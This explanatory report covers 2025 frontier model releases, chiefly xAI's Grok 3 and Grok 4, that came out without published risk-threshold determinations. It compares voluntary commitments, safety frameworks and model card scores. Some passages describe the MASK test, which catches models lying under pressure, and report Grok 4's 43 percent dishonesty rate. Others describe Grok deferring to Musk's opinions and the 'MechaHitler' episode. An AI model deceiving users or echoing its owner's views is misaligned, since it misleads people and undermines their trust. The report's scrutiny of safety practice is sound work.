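# Frontier AI models released in 2025 without published risk-threshold determinations

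## What is a threshold determination, and what had developers promised to publish?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Many of their developers have published policies on severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. These policies set levels of danger at which the company must add protections or stop. In 2025 several leading developers released new models without telling the public whether those models had reached such a level. The clearest cases are Grok 3 and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its research agent Deep Research, and Meta's Llama 4 drew related complaints about safety documents that were late, lacking in detail or missing.

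A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for, what level of risk or capability triggers action, and what it will then do. A risk threshold is a level at which the framework requires the developer to strengthen its safeguards or halt. A threshold determination is a published statement that a named model has, or has not, reached a named risk threshold. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for catastrophic risks. Nine of the frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, contain capability thresholds.

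### How a framework turns a risk into a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in the version dated April 15, 2025, spells out each step, so it makes a convenient example.

OpenAI first names the three abilities it tracks: helping with biological and chemical weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable and severe, goes beyond what people could do with older tools, and would cause harm that is either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines "severe" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

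Each kind of ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High for biology and chemistry if it meaningfully helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what the novice could have done with 2021 tools. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete every step of producing a biological threat without a human once connected to laboratory equipment.

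A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help with severe harm. OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every model that the framework covers. For each evaluation, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, which is a score suggesting that the model may have reached the capability in question. It can also run slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attempts by outside experts to extract dangerous help. The results depend heavily on elicitation, meaning how hard testers work to draw out a model's full ability. OpenAI's policy is to test with the strongest settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that rarely refuses. It still treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's ability, because users may later find better ways to get results.

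Staff put the scores into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The panel can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper study. Scores alone don't settle the finding, because the framework calls for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including evidence about how sound the tests were. If the model is at High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before release. Safeguards are measures, such as refusal training, filters and monitoring, that stop people from using a model's dangerous abilities. If the model is at Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. The panel makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision under the oversight of a board committee.

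Publication is the last step. OpenAI applied the framework the next day, April 16, 2025, when it released two models, o3 and o4-mini, with a system card, the document that reports a model's tests, limits and safeguards. (Companies also say "model card", and use the two names loosely.) OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports in its introduction the advisory group's finding that the models "do not reach the High threshold in any of our three Tracked Categories".

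That is a complete threshold determination because it tells readers which models OpenAI judged, against which threshold, for which risks, and who did the judging. OpenAI's web version of the card adds that the framework did not require a Safeguards Report, the internal document on whether protections are sufficient, because the models were below High. Although OpenAI stated its conclusion clearly, critics dispute whether the test results support it.

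A developer can also determine that a model has reached a threshold, or might have. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post about a change in company practice during 2025, distinguishes between showing that a system lacks dangerous capabilities and showing that it is safe even if it has them. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the developers that moved to the second approach for their strongest models. Publishing such a determination tells the public which protections now have to work.

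### Tests, results, determination, argument

People who complain that a model came out "without a safety report" may mean any of four things, and distinguishing them makes the complaints about 2025 releases easier to judge.

The developer may have run no dangerous-capability evaluations, or run them without publishing the results. It may have published results without saying whether the model reached a threshold. Or it may have said the model was below the threshold without publishing a below-threshold argument, meaning the evidence and reasoning that connect the results to that conclusion.

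Examples of most of these appear in Stein-Perlman (2025), *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critical review by a writer who tracks AI companies' safety practices. Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber risks but shared no results, and Amazon did much the same with the limited testing of its Nova models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic gave both results and verdicts, but Stein-Perlman objects that they usually did not explain how the results supported the verdicts. Anthropic, for instance, reported that Claude Sonnet 4 remained below its threshold of concern for bioweapons and listed many scores, but mostly did not explain what the cut-offs on its tests meant or which tests had led to that conclusion.

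A missing determination is the easiest gap to overlook, because a card can be full of test results and still not contain one. Near the front, the o3 card reports tests of whether the model declines harmful requests, and on OpenAI's standard set o3 got full marks for its handling of requests about violent wrongdoing. Those results are evidence about safeguards, but OpenAI's High threshold concerns ability, and a model that refuses every harmful request can still have the ability to help with one.

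Scores on dangerous-capability evaluations come closer to a threshold determination, but readers also need to know what score would have worried the company, and Stein-Perlman found that companies often leave this out. Under OpenAI's rules, even that number would not be enough, because a score past the indicative threshold means only that the model may have reached the capability, and the advisory group then weighs the rest of the evidence. Outsiders can use the scores to form their own opinion of the model, but they won't know the company's opinion until the company publishes it.

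Frameworks that rely on numbers are a partial exception. METR notes that xAI's framework, unlike most of the others, relies heavily on quantitative benchmarks. xAI calls a test score that a model must meet before the company may deploy it a "risk acceptance criterion". If a developer publishes both the criterion and the model's score on the same test under the same conditions, anyone can compare them. Without the score, readers can learn only what the company intended to check.

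The usual argument for publication, as given in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), is that published results give the public evidence for safety claims and let third parties examine the methods. By 2025, most of the companies at issue had promised to publish, some more than once.

### The White House commitments of 2023

On July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archived copy of the official fact sheet, lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The sixth of the eight commitments concerns public reporting. In the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promise to publish reports for "all new significant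 model public releases within scope". Each report should include the safety evaluations conducted (including those of dangerous capabilities, to the extent that disclosure is responsible), the model's significant limitations, its effects on society and the results of adversarial testing.

In the July text, "within scope" meant models more powerful overall than the industry frontier of the time, which the text illustrated with examples including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read strictly, it did not cover a model that only equalled the best one on the market. Eight more companies signed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*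 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the September wording covered models more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced one, a much lower bar for a company that trails its rivals. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen. xAI did not sign in any of the three rounds.

The July text includes no commitment to set risk thresholds. A company could therefore list every evaluation and meet the sixth commitment as written without saying whether its model was dangerous by its own standards.

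Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen signatories on thirty yes-or-no indicators, using what the companies had published up to the end of 2024, and the average score was 53 percent. They also fault the design of the commitments, because much of the wording is vague and the government set up no mechanism to monitor compliance or inform the public about it. All sixteen companies did report their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. President Biden's executive order on AI was later rescinded, but the companies' promises were not part of it and nobody withdrew them.

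### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Developers' promises first covered risk thresholds ten months later, on May 21, 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the sixteen original signatories, including xAI, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. It also quotes xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, who welcomed the commitments as agreement on basic safety standards and a foundation for regulation. More organisations had joined by February 7, 2025, when officials last updated the UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

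The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024) is a short text, which AGORA reproduces in full. Four parts matter for the 2025 releases.

Signatories must set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. They must then assess whether a model has breached those thresholds and monitor how close it is to doing so. They must also assess risks before deployment, so a company that kept these commitments would have had at least an internal assessment of its model's risks by release day.

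Developers may develop and deploy a model further only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. If no mitigation can achieve that, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all."

Developers must be publicly transparent about how they do all of this, except where publication would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share the withheld details with trusted parties, including their home governments.

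And they had to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

Signatories did not explicitly promise to publish a determination for each model, but the text can be read that way. They must assess whether a model has breached a threshold and be publicly transparent about how they implement that duty, and it is hard to see how a company could be transparent about an assessment while withholding its outcome. The exception could justify withholding test questions or detailed results on pathogens, but a one-sentence verdict like the one for o3 reveals neither. However, "transparency on the implementation" could also mean describing the company's general process without reporting on any particular model. Reading the text as a promise to publish each determination fits the document's purpose better, though a company could adopt the narrower reading without contradicting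 anything in it.

xAI never signed the White House document, but in Seoul it did promise to report publicly on its frontier models. In the opening section of the Seoul text, the signatories affirm a list of existing best practices, including publicly reporting a model's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. This wording is almost identical to the heading of the White House's sixth commitment, but the Seoul text leaves out the detailed list of what a report should contain.

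### What the texts leave open

Neither document sets a deadline for an individual model's report. The White House text ties reports to public releases but does not specify how soon after a release they must appear. The Seoul text sets a date only for the frameworks.

The White House text uses the phrase "significant model public releases" and the Seoul text refers to deploying models, but neither defines release or deployment. Developers often put a model out first as an experimental or preview release, which the public can use but which the developer does not yet call final. A company can then argue that the report is due with the final version, while critics answer that the risk begins when people can use the model.

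Some companies made firmer promises of their own. OpenAI's framework says that for "major deployments" it will publish the scope of its testing, its evaluations for each tracked risk and its reasons for deploying, with redactions where necessary. OpenAI's announcement *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promises findings "with each frontier model release". This sets the timing but lets OpenAI decide which models count as frontier models. METR quotes similar promises from other companies. Anthropic promises summaries of its capability and safeguards reports when it deploys a model, and Amazon promises information about its evaluations in connection with a launch. Microsoft says it will share a model's risk classification, which comes closest to promising a determination outright.

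The companies made all of these promises voluntarily. Most of the industry's risk management measures were still voluntary in early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), although California and the European Union have written some of them into law. OpenAI has published a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet those rules.

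Google DeepMind and xAI promised less. METR collected their passages on accountability from the policy versions current in December 2025, some of which are newer than the releases in dispute. Google DeepMind says it aims to inform government authorities if a model reaches a threshold and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, and that it may consider telling other outside organisations. xAI "aims to keep the public informed about our risk management policies", a sentence that does not mention its models.

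## What did xAI disclose when it released Grok 3 and Grok 4?

xAI's sentence about keeping the public informed goes back to the first version of its safety framework, a draft that xAI published on February 10, 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. The draft Risk Management Framework is eight pages long, and two statements in its first paragraph matter for everything that followed. xAI expected the framework "to apply to future models not currently in development", and it planned to release an updated version within three months.

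### A framework with the numbers missing

Under the draft, xAI would choose benchmarks (standardised tests), set a threshold score for each, and run future models on them before public deployment. It would count its safeguards as adequate only if the scores fell within the thresholds. The proposed tests for misuse covered practical virology, errors in biological lab protocols, hazardous knowledge and hacking. For loss of control, xAI proposed to measure how often a model lies under pressure, and whether it values gaining power or protecting its own goals from change. The draft focuses on misuse that could kill more than a hundred people or cause over $1 billion in damage, a much lower bar than the thousands of deaths or grave injuries in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

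xAI's draft did not set the thresholds. It printed "X%" in place of each number, with an example in brackets, such as 15 percent for the virology test, and said xAI would choose the benchmarks and set the thresholds in a future version. xAI also acknowledged that its plans for loss of control were "not yet fully developed". *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a later review of the industry's promises, describes the draft as largely made up of placeholders. That is accurate for the part that would have decided whether xAI could release a model, but a little harsh on the passages about emergencies, where xAI said fairly concretely when it would call the police or shut a system down.

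xAI also left itself a lot of room. It wrote that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks on a particular benchmark, for instance if a model helped cyber defenders more than attackers. On publication, it said only that it "may publish" certain kinds of information, among them benchmark results that it would share with "relevant audiences" at major releases. A company could have followed this draft to the letter while testing a model, finding it over a threshold, releasing it anyway and telling the public nothing.

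### Grok 3 fell outside the draft

Musk presented Grok 3 about a week later. Axios published *Elon Musk unveils Grok 3 chatbot* (2025) on February 18, and xAI published its own announcement, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), on February 19. xAI called Grok 3 its most advanced model yet and said it had trained the model with ten times the computing power of previous leading models.

Grok 3 was ready to demonstrate on February 18, so it was plainly in development on February 10 and the draft did not cover it. On February 20, after Grok 3 was released, xAI posted a revised draft with a new exemption that allowed Grok to answer dangerous requests if the information was already easy to find, for example by an internet search. xAI chose not to extend the framework's scope to its new flagship, and it kept the placeholders and the promise of an update within three months.

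xAI therefore broke no promise in its own framework by releasing Grok 3 without a threshold determination. The Seoul commitments are another matter. In that text, xAI had promised to assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them, and nothing in the promise exempts models that a company has already started building. The text, as AGORA reproduces it, does let companies' approaches evolve as the science develops, provided they explain the changes in public. That helps a company whose testing methods are immature, but it is hard to stretch into permission to leave out the model it is about to release.

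xAI had one more possible defence, which was that Grok 3 wasn't finished. It called the release an "early preview", and Axios reported that the reasoning version was in beta and still in training. A safety document might then have followed with the final version.

None did, as far as the Future of Life Institute could find. The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, and it gathered evidence on seven AI companies between March 24 and June 24, 2025. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the entry for Grok 3 lists no model card and no reported tests for biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI research or deception. The institute also checked xAI's announcement post and found no safety evaluations there. Its expert panel gave xAI an F for risk assessment, with a score of zero. (That grade concerns Grok 3 only, because the panel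 finished scoring in early July without taking Grok 4 into account.)

xAI did answer the institute's survey, which went out on May 28, and its answers say more about the testing of Grok 3 than anything it published at launch. The company said it had not commissioned any independent organisation to test the model for dangerous capabilities before release. It had not trained a version of the model to excel at dangerous tasks, a form of elicitation that can reveal how far a model's abilities go. OpenAI had not done this either, but OpenAI explained that it tested a version without refusal training instead, and xAI gave no explanation. xAI listed four technical safety staff in all, three working on AI safety engineering and one on product safety. It described its framework as published, with "implementation in progress".

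One of xAI's answers is weak evidence that it ran safety tests on Grok 3. The institute asked whether the company had released the same version of its flagship model that went through the final round of safety evaluations, and xAI answered yes. The evidence is weak because all three available answers assumed that a final round had taken place, so a company that had run no such evaluations could not have answered accurately. The answer also doesn't include what any tests covered or found.

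xAI published its first model card in August 2025, according to the critical post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, and that card was for Grok 4. Grok 3 had by then been in public use for six months without a card of its own, and xAI had already replaced it as the flagship.

### Two deadlines

xAI faced two separate deadlines in the first half of 2025, and press coverage sometimes confuses them. The first came from the Seoul commitments, which required a published safety framework by the Paris summit in February. The second was xAI's own promise to update its draft within three months, which made the update due on May 10.

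Whether xAI met the first promise depends on whether a draft without thresholds counts as a framework. In a press release of February 19, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, named xAI, Meta and Mistral AI among the majority of signatories that had not fulfilled every part of the promise. This seems right, because signatories had promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and xAI published a draft on time but put off setting them.

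xAI clearly missed the second deadline. The Midas Project pointed out that May 10 had passed without an update, and Çelebi (2025) reported the same on May 14 in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. Counting three months from the revised draft would move the deadline to May 20, but xAI missed that date too. xAI (2025) eventually published an updated framework dated August 20, more than three months after the May 10 deadline.

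*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives a different figure for the delay, six months, because it counts from the Seoul deadline in February 2025. Çelebi's article says the draft was released at the "AI Seoul Summit", but that summit took place in May 2024, and the February 2025 summit was in Paris.

The delay mattered because xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, two months after the update was due, when its only public framework was still the February draft. It is unclear whether the draft covered Grok 4. xAI never defined "in development", and its announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), traced the new model to trends the company had noticed while working on Grok 3's reasoning version. If that work was already under way in February, the draft exempted Grok 4 as well, and xAI had no published framework that applied to any model it had released.

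### The launch of Grok 4

Musk and several xAI researchers presented Grok 4 in a livestream late on July 9, 2025. They said it had the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very advanced problems. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* reported that Musk called the model "Ph.D. level in everything" and, a minute later, better than that. He also claimed that it could invent new technologies by the end of the year and discover new physics within two years, according to Buntz (2025) in *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields*. Musk said such progress would most likely be good for humanity.

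These were sales claims and shouldn't be read as test results. Still, a model with doctoral-level ability in every subject would have it in virology and chemistry, two fields in which xAI's own draft proposed testing for dangerous capabilities. If xAI believed Musk's claims, it had a strong reason to check Grok 4 against a threshold and publish the result.

xAI could also no longer argue that the model was unfinished. It called Grok 4 the most intelligent model in the world and immediately made it available to paying subscribers and developers.

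xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, as the software developer Willison (2025) noted in July while discussing whether developers could trust the company. The newsletter The Batch, in *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, also reported that xAI had neither published a model card nor described how it built the model. On July 17, eight days after the launch, Nolan (2025) wrote in Fortune, in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, that xAI had not responded when the magazine asked whether a card existed or would be published. Nolan also reads the Seoul commitments as requiring transparency about the outcomes of risk assessments. On that reading, xAI should have published its conclusion about Grok 4's risks regardless of what its own draft covered.

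### The critics and the reply

The best-known criticism came from two researchers at rival companies. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote on X that he had hesitated to post because he worked at a competitor. Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal* quotes his objections. Barak said that xAI had released no system card and no information about any safety or dangerous-capability evaluations, and that it was unclear whether the company had done any safety training. He added that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, which outsiders could test. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called it "reckless" to launch Grok 4 without documenting any safety testing. He granted that OpenAI and Google had problems of their own, but wrote that they, unlike xAI, at least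 did something to assess safety before deployment and recorded what they found.

Barak and Marks had a stake in rival companies, so they had an obvious interest in making xAI look bad. This hardly matters for their central claim, that xAI had not published a card, since anyone could check it and writers with no such stake reported the same thing.

xAI disclosed less than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but it was not the only major developer to disclose little. The Future of Life Institute found that, of the seven companies it assessed, only those three reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities. Meta gave almost no detail about its tests, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report on its R1 model contained nothing on safety evaluations. This complicates the comparisons made by Marks, who described xAI as breaking with practices that other major developers followed,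 and Barak, who in Al-Sibai's account counted Meta and DeepSeek among the companies that customarily publish cards.

Marks's strongest claim was "xAI does not". He was right if he meant that xAI did not document its findings, but if he meant that it did not assess safety at all, he was inferring this from the lack of documents. In another post, which Nolan quotes, Marks was more careful, wondering which evaluations xAI had run, whether it had done them properly and whether the results called for additional safeguards.

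Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser and a director of the Center for AI Safety, replied on X that it was "false" to say that xAI had done no dangerous-capability evaluations, but he gave no results.

Hendrycks was in a good position to know whether xAI had run the tests, so his public denial that it had skipped them is some evidence that it ran them. But the denial doesn't answer Barak's complaint that there was no information about evaluations, which was still true after Hendrycks posted. If Hendrycks was right, xAI ran the tests and kept the results to itself, which is arguably a less serious failing than not testing at all.

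Readers still lacked almost everything they needed to judge the model. Hendrycks did not name the tests, so they could have been the full set from the February draft or a couple of multiple-choice quizzes. He also did not describe the elicitation, and weak elicitation can produce a misleadingly low score. The press accounts of his post do not establish whether the testing took place before July 9.

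Even the scores would not have amounted to a threshold determination, because in July 2025 xAI's published thresholds still had "X%" in place of numbers. The company may have had numerical thresholds internally, and someone there may have decided that Grok 4 was acceptable under them, but Hendrycks claimed neither. xAI first published test results for the model in its *Grok 4 model card* (2025), dated August 20, six weeks after the launch.

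### Faults that users found first

Grok 4's behaviour after launch offers some indirect evidence of how well xAI had tested it. Marks pointed to examples in which the model looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own on political subjects, including the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. xAI acknowledged the problem and explained that Grok 4, when asked what it thought, reasoned that an AI has no opinions and searched for what Musk or xAI had said. When asked for its surname, the model also searched the internet, found a viral meme and could answer "MechaHitler". xAI said it had investigated at once and changed the prompts, the standing instructions it gives the model.

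The meme came from an earlier version of Grok, which called itself by that name and praised Hitler on July 8, the day before the launch. xAI apologised for the episode, which is not direct evidence of how Grok 4 was tested. But Willison quotes a comment by Ian Bicking that a change of prompt can't push other companies' models so far. Willison adds that, even if a prompt change did unlock the behaviour, xAI must be much laxer about model safety than other providers.

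The faults in Grok 4 itself are better evidence, because ordinary questions triggered them. Either xAI's testers had not asked the model for its surname or its opinions, or they had seen the answers and xAI released the model anyway. Both possibilities reflect badly on xAI's checks of the model's everyday behavior. The faults have much less bearing on Hendrycks's claim, since a team could test thoroughly for dangerous capabilities without finding the surname problem.

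## What did xAI's later documents reveal?

xAI's Grok 4 model card and the final version of its safety framework, which it had published as a draft in February, are both dated August 20, 2025, six weeks after Grok 4 launched. They gave outsiders the first official figures on Grok 4's dangerous capabilities. In the framework, xAI dropped most of the draft's example thresholds and set two limits, one of which it carried over from the draft. Within a week, xAI released a model that exceeded the carried-over limit.

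### Which Grok 4 does the card describe?

In the card, xAI named biology as the area of highest concern and wrote that Grok 4's abilities there "significantly exceed human expert baselines". It judged the overall risk to be low only after taking its safeguards into account. These were safety training, filters that block questions about biological and chemical weapons, and the system prompt (Grok's standing instructions). In the system prompt, xAI told Grok 4 to refuse clearly criminal requests and warned it about jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals. Because xAI's low-risk judgment depends on these safeguards, it matters when the company introduced them.

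The wording suggests that xAI was describing Grok 4 as it stood in August. xAI wrote that it had put the system prompt in place "as of this writing", and that its results were for the versions of Grok 4 "now available to our customers". It gave no dates for the filters or the tests, and it did not claim to have run any test before July 9. xAI was more specific a week later in its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), which covers a coding model. It wrote that it had evaluated the model before release, and it specified which tests it had run on the final version and which on a near-final one.

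xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, offers a little evidence that the company did test Grok 4 before deployment, as Dan Hendrycks insisted in July. The card describes the "pre-deployment safety testing" of Grok 4.1 as largely similar to the testing in the Grok 4 card. But this could mean only that xAI reused the same tests.

Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' evaluation reports who also wrote *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, says Grok 4 had no meaningful guardrails when it came out in July. If he is right, xAI didn't add most of the safeguards described in the model card until after the launch.

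The card's scores for dangerous knowledge are fair evidence about the July product, because xAI removed the safeguards before testing and the scores therefore depend mainly on the trained model. Unless xAI retrained Grok 4 during the summer, which the card doesn't mention, the model that people could use on July 9 had roughly the same abilities. The card also reports that Grok 4 answered between 0 and 1 percent of harmful requests, but that figure isn't fair evidence about July because it depends heavily on prompts and filters, which a company can change quickly. xAI did change Grok 4's prompts in July, after the episodes with its surname and Musk's opinions. For up to six weeks, the public may have been using a model that scored better than experts in virology, and nobody outside xAI can tell when its safeguards were put in place.

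### Grok 4 beside the draft's example thresholds

The table compares the example thresholds and reference scores in xAI's February draft with the August card's scores for Grok 4's API version, which xAI sells to developers and businesses.

| Test | What it asks of a model | Example threshold in the draft | Reference score in the draft | Grok 4 (API) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Solve practical problems from virology lab work | 15% | 22.1%, expert virologists | 60% |
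| WMDP-Bio | Answer multiple-choice questions that stand in for knowledge useful in making bioweapons | 65% | 82.2%, GPT-4 | 87% |
| BioLP-bench | Find the mistake that the testers planted in a biology lab protocol | 20% | 38.4%, average expert | 47% |
| Cybench | Complete professional-level hacking challenges | 30% | 35%, leading model of 2024 | 43% |
| WMDP-Cyber | Answer multiple-choice questions that stand in for knowledge useful in cyberattacks | 50% | 55.3%, GPT-4 | 79% |

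Grok 4 scored above the example threshold on all five tests, and four times the threshold on VCT. The draft also listed an example threshold of 50 percent for a sixth test, ProtocolQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about repairing faulty lab protocols. xAI left ProtocolQA out of the Grok 4 model card, but in November it reported Grok 4's score as 76 percent, for comparison with Grok 4.1.

Six out of six looks damning, but several things weaken the comparison.

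xAI never adopted the numbers in this table, which were illustrations in a draft that may not have covered Grok 4 at all. The table therefore doesn't prove that xAI broke a rule.

It is also unclear whether xAI meant the examples as limits on what a model knows or on what it will tell a user once its safeguards are on. xAI wrote in the draft that safeguards are adequate "only if Grok's performance on the relevant benchmarks is within stated thresholds". This suggests scores with the safeguards on, since a well-guarded model would refuse many of the questions and score low. The reference scores support the same reading. GPT-4, released in 2023, was already above the examples on both WMDP tests in the table, and the best models of January 2025 scored 35.4 percent on VCT, more than twice the example. Models that had long been on the market would have exceeded limits on raw ability at these levels,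 and it is hard to believe that xAI intended that.

If xAI did mean scores with the safeguards on, the table compares unlike things, because xAI measured Grok 4 with the safeguards off. The card doesn't include the safeguards-on scores that would settle the matter. Stein-Perlman notices the same ambiguity and thinks that even a low score with safeguards on would mean little. In his view, once a model has a dangerous ability, what matters most is how well the safeguards withstand people trying to defeat them, which a fixed list of test questions doesn't measure.

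Grok 4's VCT result covers only the text questions, whereas the example threshold and the experts' 22.1 percent refer to the full test, which also includes questions with images. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists a VCT score of 55 percent for Grok 4 without explaining the change. xAI may have added the image questions. The consumer version of Grok 4 scored 71 percent on the text questions. These differences matter for ranking models, but all three scores are far above 15 percent.

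The table therefore doesn't prove a violation, but it contains scores that readers lacked when Grok 4 launched in July. With those scores, anyone who had the draft could have asked which kind of threshold xAI meant and whether Grok 4 met it. By the time xAI published the scores, it had withdrawn the examples.

### The cyber tester whose name disappeared

xAI conceded that Grok 4 had strong abilities in biology and chemistry, and relied on safeguards there. For hacking, it argued instead that the model wasn't good enough to need special protection. It acknowledged that Grok 4's cyber knowledge was a significant step up from earlier models, but wrote that third-party testing put the model's "end-to-end offensive cyber capabilities" below the level of a human professional. It concluded that training and instructing Grok to refuse hacking requests was enough, without the narrow filters it used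 for biology and chemistry.

The argument could be correct even though Grok 4 solved 43 percent of the Cybench challenges. Each challenge is a self-contained puzzle, and a model can be good at these puzzles but still fail to carry out a whole attack. According to xAI's August framework, the outside testers used realistic tasks in which a model must find many weaknesses and exploit them in sequence. The conclusion therefore depends on the outside testing, since xAI's own scores do little to support it.

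The first version of the card attributed that testing to the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced AI. Stein-Perlman reports that xAI removed the institute's name and a separate paragraph on August 21 or 22 without announcing the change. xAI kept the claim about what the testing had shown, and the card still reads "Last updated: August 20".

Stein-Perlman finds this somewhat suspicious, though he writes that he doesn't know what happened. The institute may not have agreed to let xAI name it publicly, or xAI may have named the wrong tester by mistake. A less innocent possibility is that the institute objected to xAI's summary of its findings. No public evidence favours any of these explanations over the others.

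Someone who read the card on August 20 could have asked the institute whether xAI had reported its work fairly. Readers of the current version can't tell whom to ask, which tasks the testers used, or whether they did the work before July 9. The card still mentions the institute once, as the developer of Inspect, the open-source software xAI used to run the Cybench challenges. Anyone can download Inspect, so this mention isn't evidence that the institute tested Grok 4.

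### The two limits in the August framework

The August framework has no exemption for models in development, so from then on xAI had a published policy that clearly covered the models it was selling. xAI kept VCT, WMDP, BioLP-bench and Cybench on its list of tests but set no thresholds for them. Instead, it set two risk acceptance criteria and said it planned to add more.

For misuse, xAI will deploy a system only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries" about biology and chemistry, drawn from an internal question set that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The framework also lists steps towards a weapon that xAI restricts its models from helping with in detail, such as planning an attack, getting round controls on supplies, obtaining dangerous pathogens or chemicals, and carrying out certain laboratory methods. The 1-in-20 limit applies only to safeguards,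 so a model that knew more virology than human experts could still pass if a filter blocked nearly all of the questions. xAI did not specify whether the limit also applies to questions that come with a jailbreak, which can produce very different results.

For loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, xAI requires a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on a test called MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge). For each of the test's 1,000 questions, the tester first puts the model in a situation where it has a reason to lie. In one case, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester then asks about the same fact in a neutral setting to find out what the model believes, and compares the two answers. The first answer counts as a lie if it explicitly contradicts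 a belief the model holds consistently. The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions that the model answers with a lie.

The MASK limit was the only example number in xAI's February draft that became a rule. xAI adopted the proposed "<50%" unchanged, but dropped four proposed limits on a model's values, including one on whether it favours gaining power, and all six misuse examples.

Grok 4 had exceeded the six numerical limits that xAI dropped and met the one it kept. That could look self-serving, but there is a good reason for the change in biology and chemistry, which even Stein-Perlman, who calls the framework "dreadful" in his title, accepts. Once a company accepts that its model has a dangerous ability and relies on safeguards, a limit on ability no longer serves a purpose. That reasoning doesn't apply to hacking, where xAI still argued that Grok 4 lacked the ability. xAI didn't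 publish a cyber score that would change its conclusion, so readers can't tell how much better at hacking a future Grok would have to be.

xAI loosened the text elsewhere too. In the draft it had tied the adequacy of its safeguards directly to the thresholds, whereas in August xAI wrote that the need for certain safeguards "may depend" on test results. The passages on emergencies, which were the most concrete part of the draft, changed in the same direction. In February xAI wrote that it "would immediately notify" the relevant law enforcement agencies of an imminent threat. In August it wrote that it "may notify" them if it decides that this is warranted, and it made the same change from "would" to "may" in the passage on temporarily shutting a system down. It also kept the clause under which the benefits of a release may outweigh a bad result on a particular test.

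### How Grok 4 measured up

Grok 4's API version had a MASK dishonesty rate of 43 percent, below xAI's limit of 50 percent. xAI said an instruction in the system prompt sharply reduced the model's deception. The 43 percent appears to include that effect, and xAI gave no score without the instruction. If the July product lacked the instruction, its rate was probably higher, but nobody outside the company can say whether it was above the limit. The model card has no MASK result for the consumer version, which most people use.

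The card has no result for the restricted-query limit either. The closest figure is the near-zero rate of answering harmful requests, but xAI measured that on a different set of questions, all of which showed a clear intention to commit a serious crime. That test therefore excludes requests for a laboratory method that don't state a purpose, which are exactly the sort of question a restricted-topic filter should catch.

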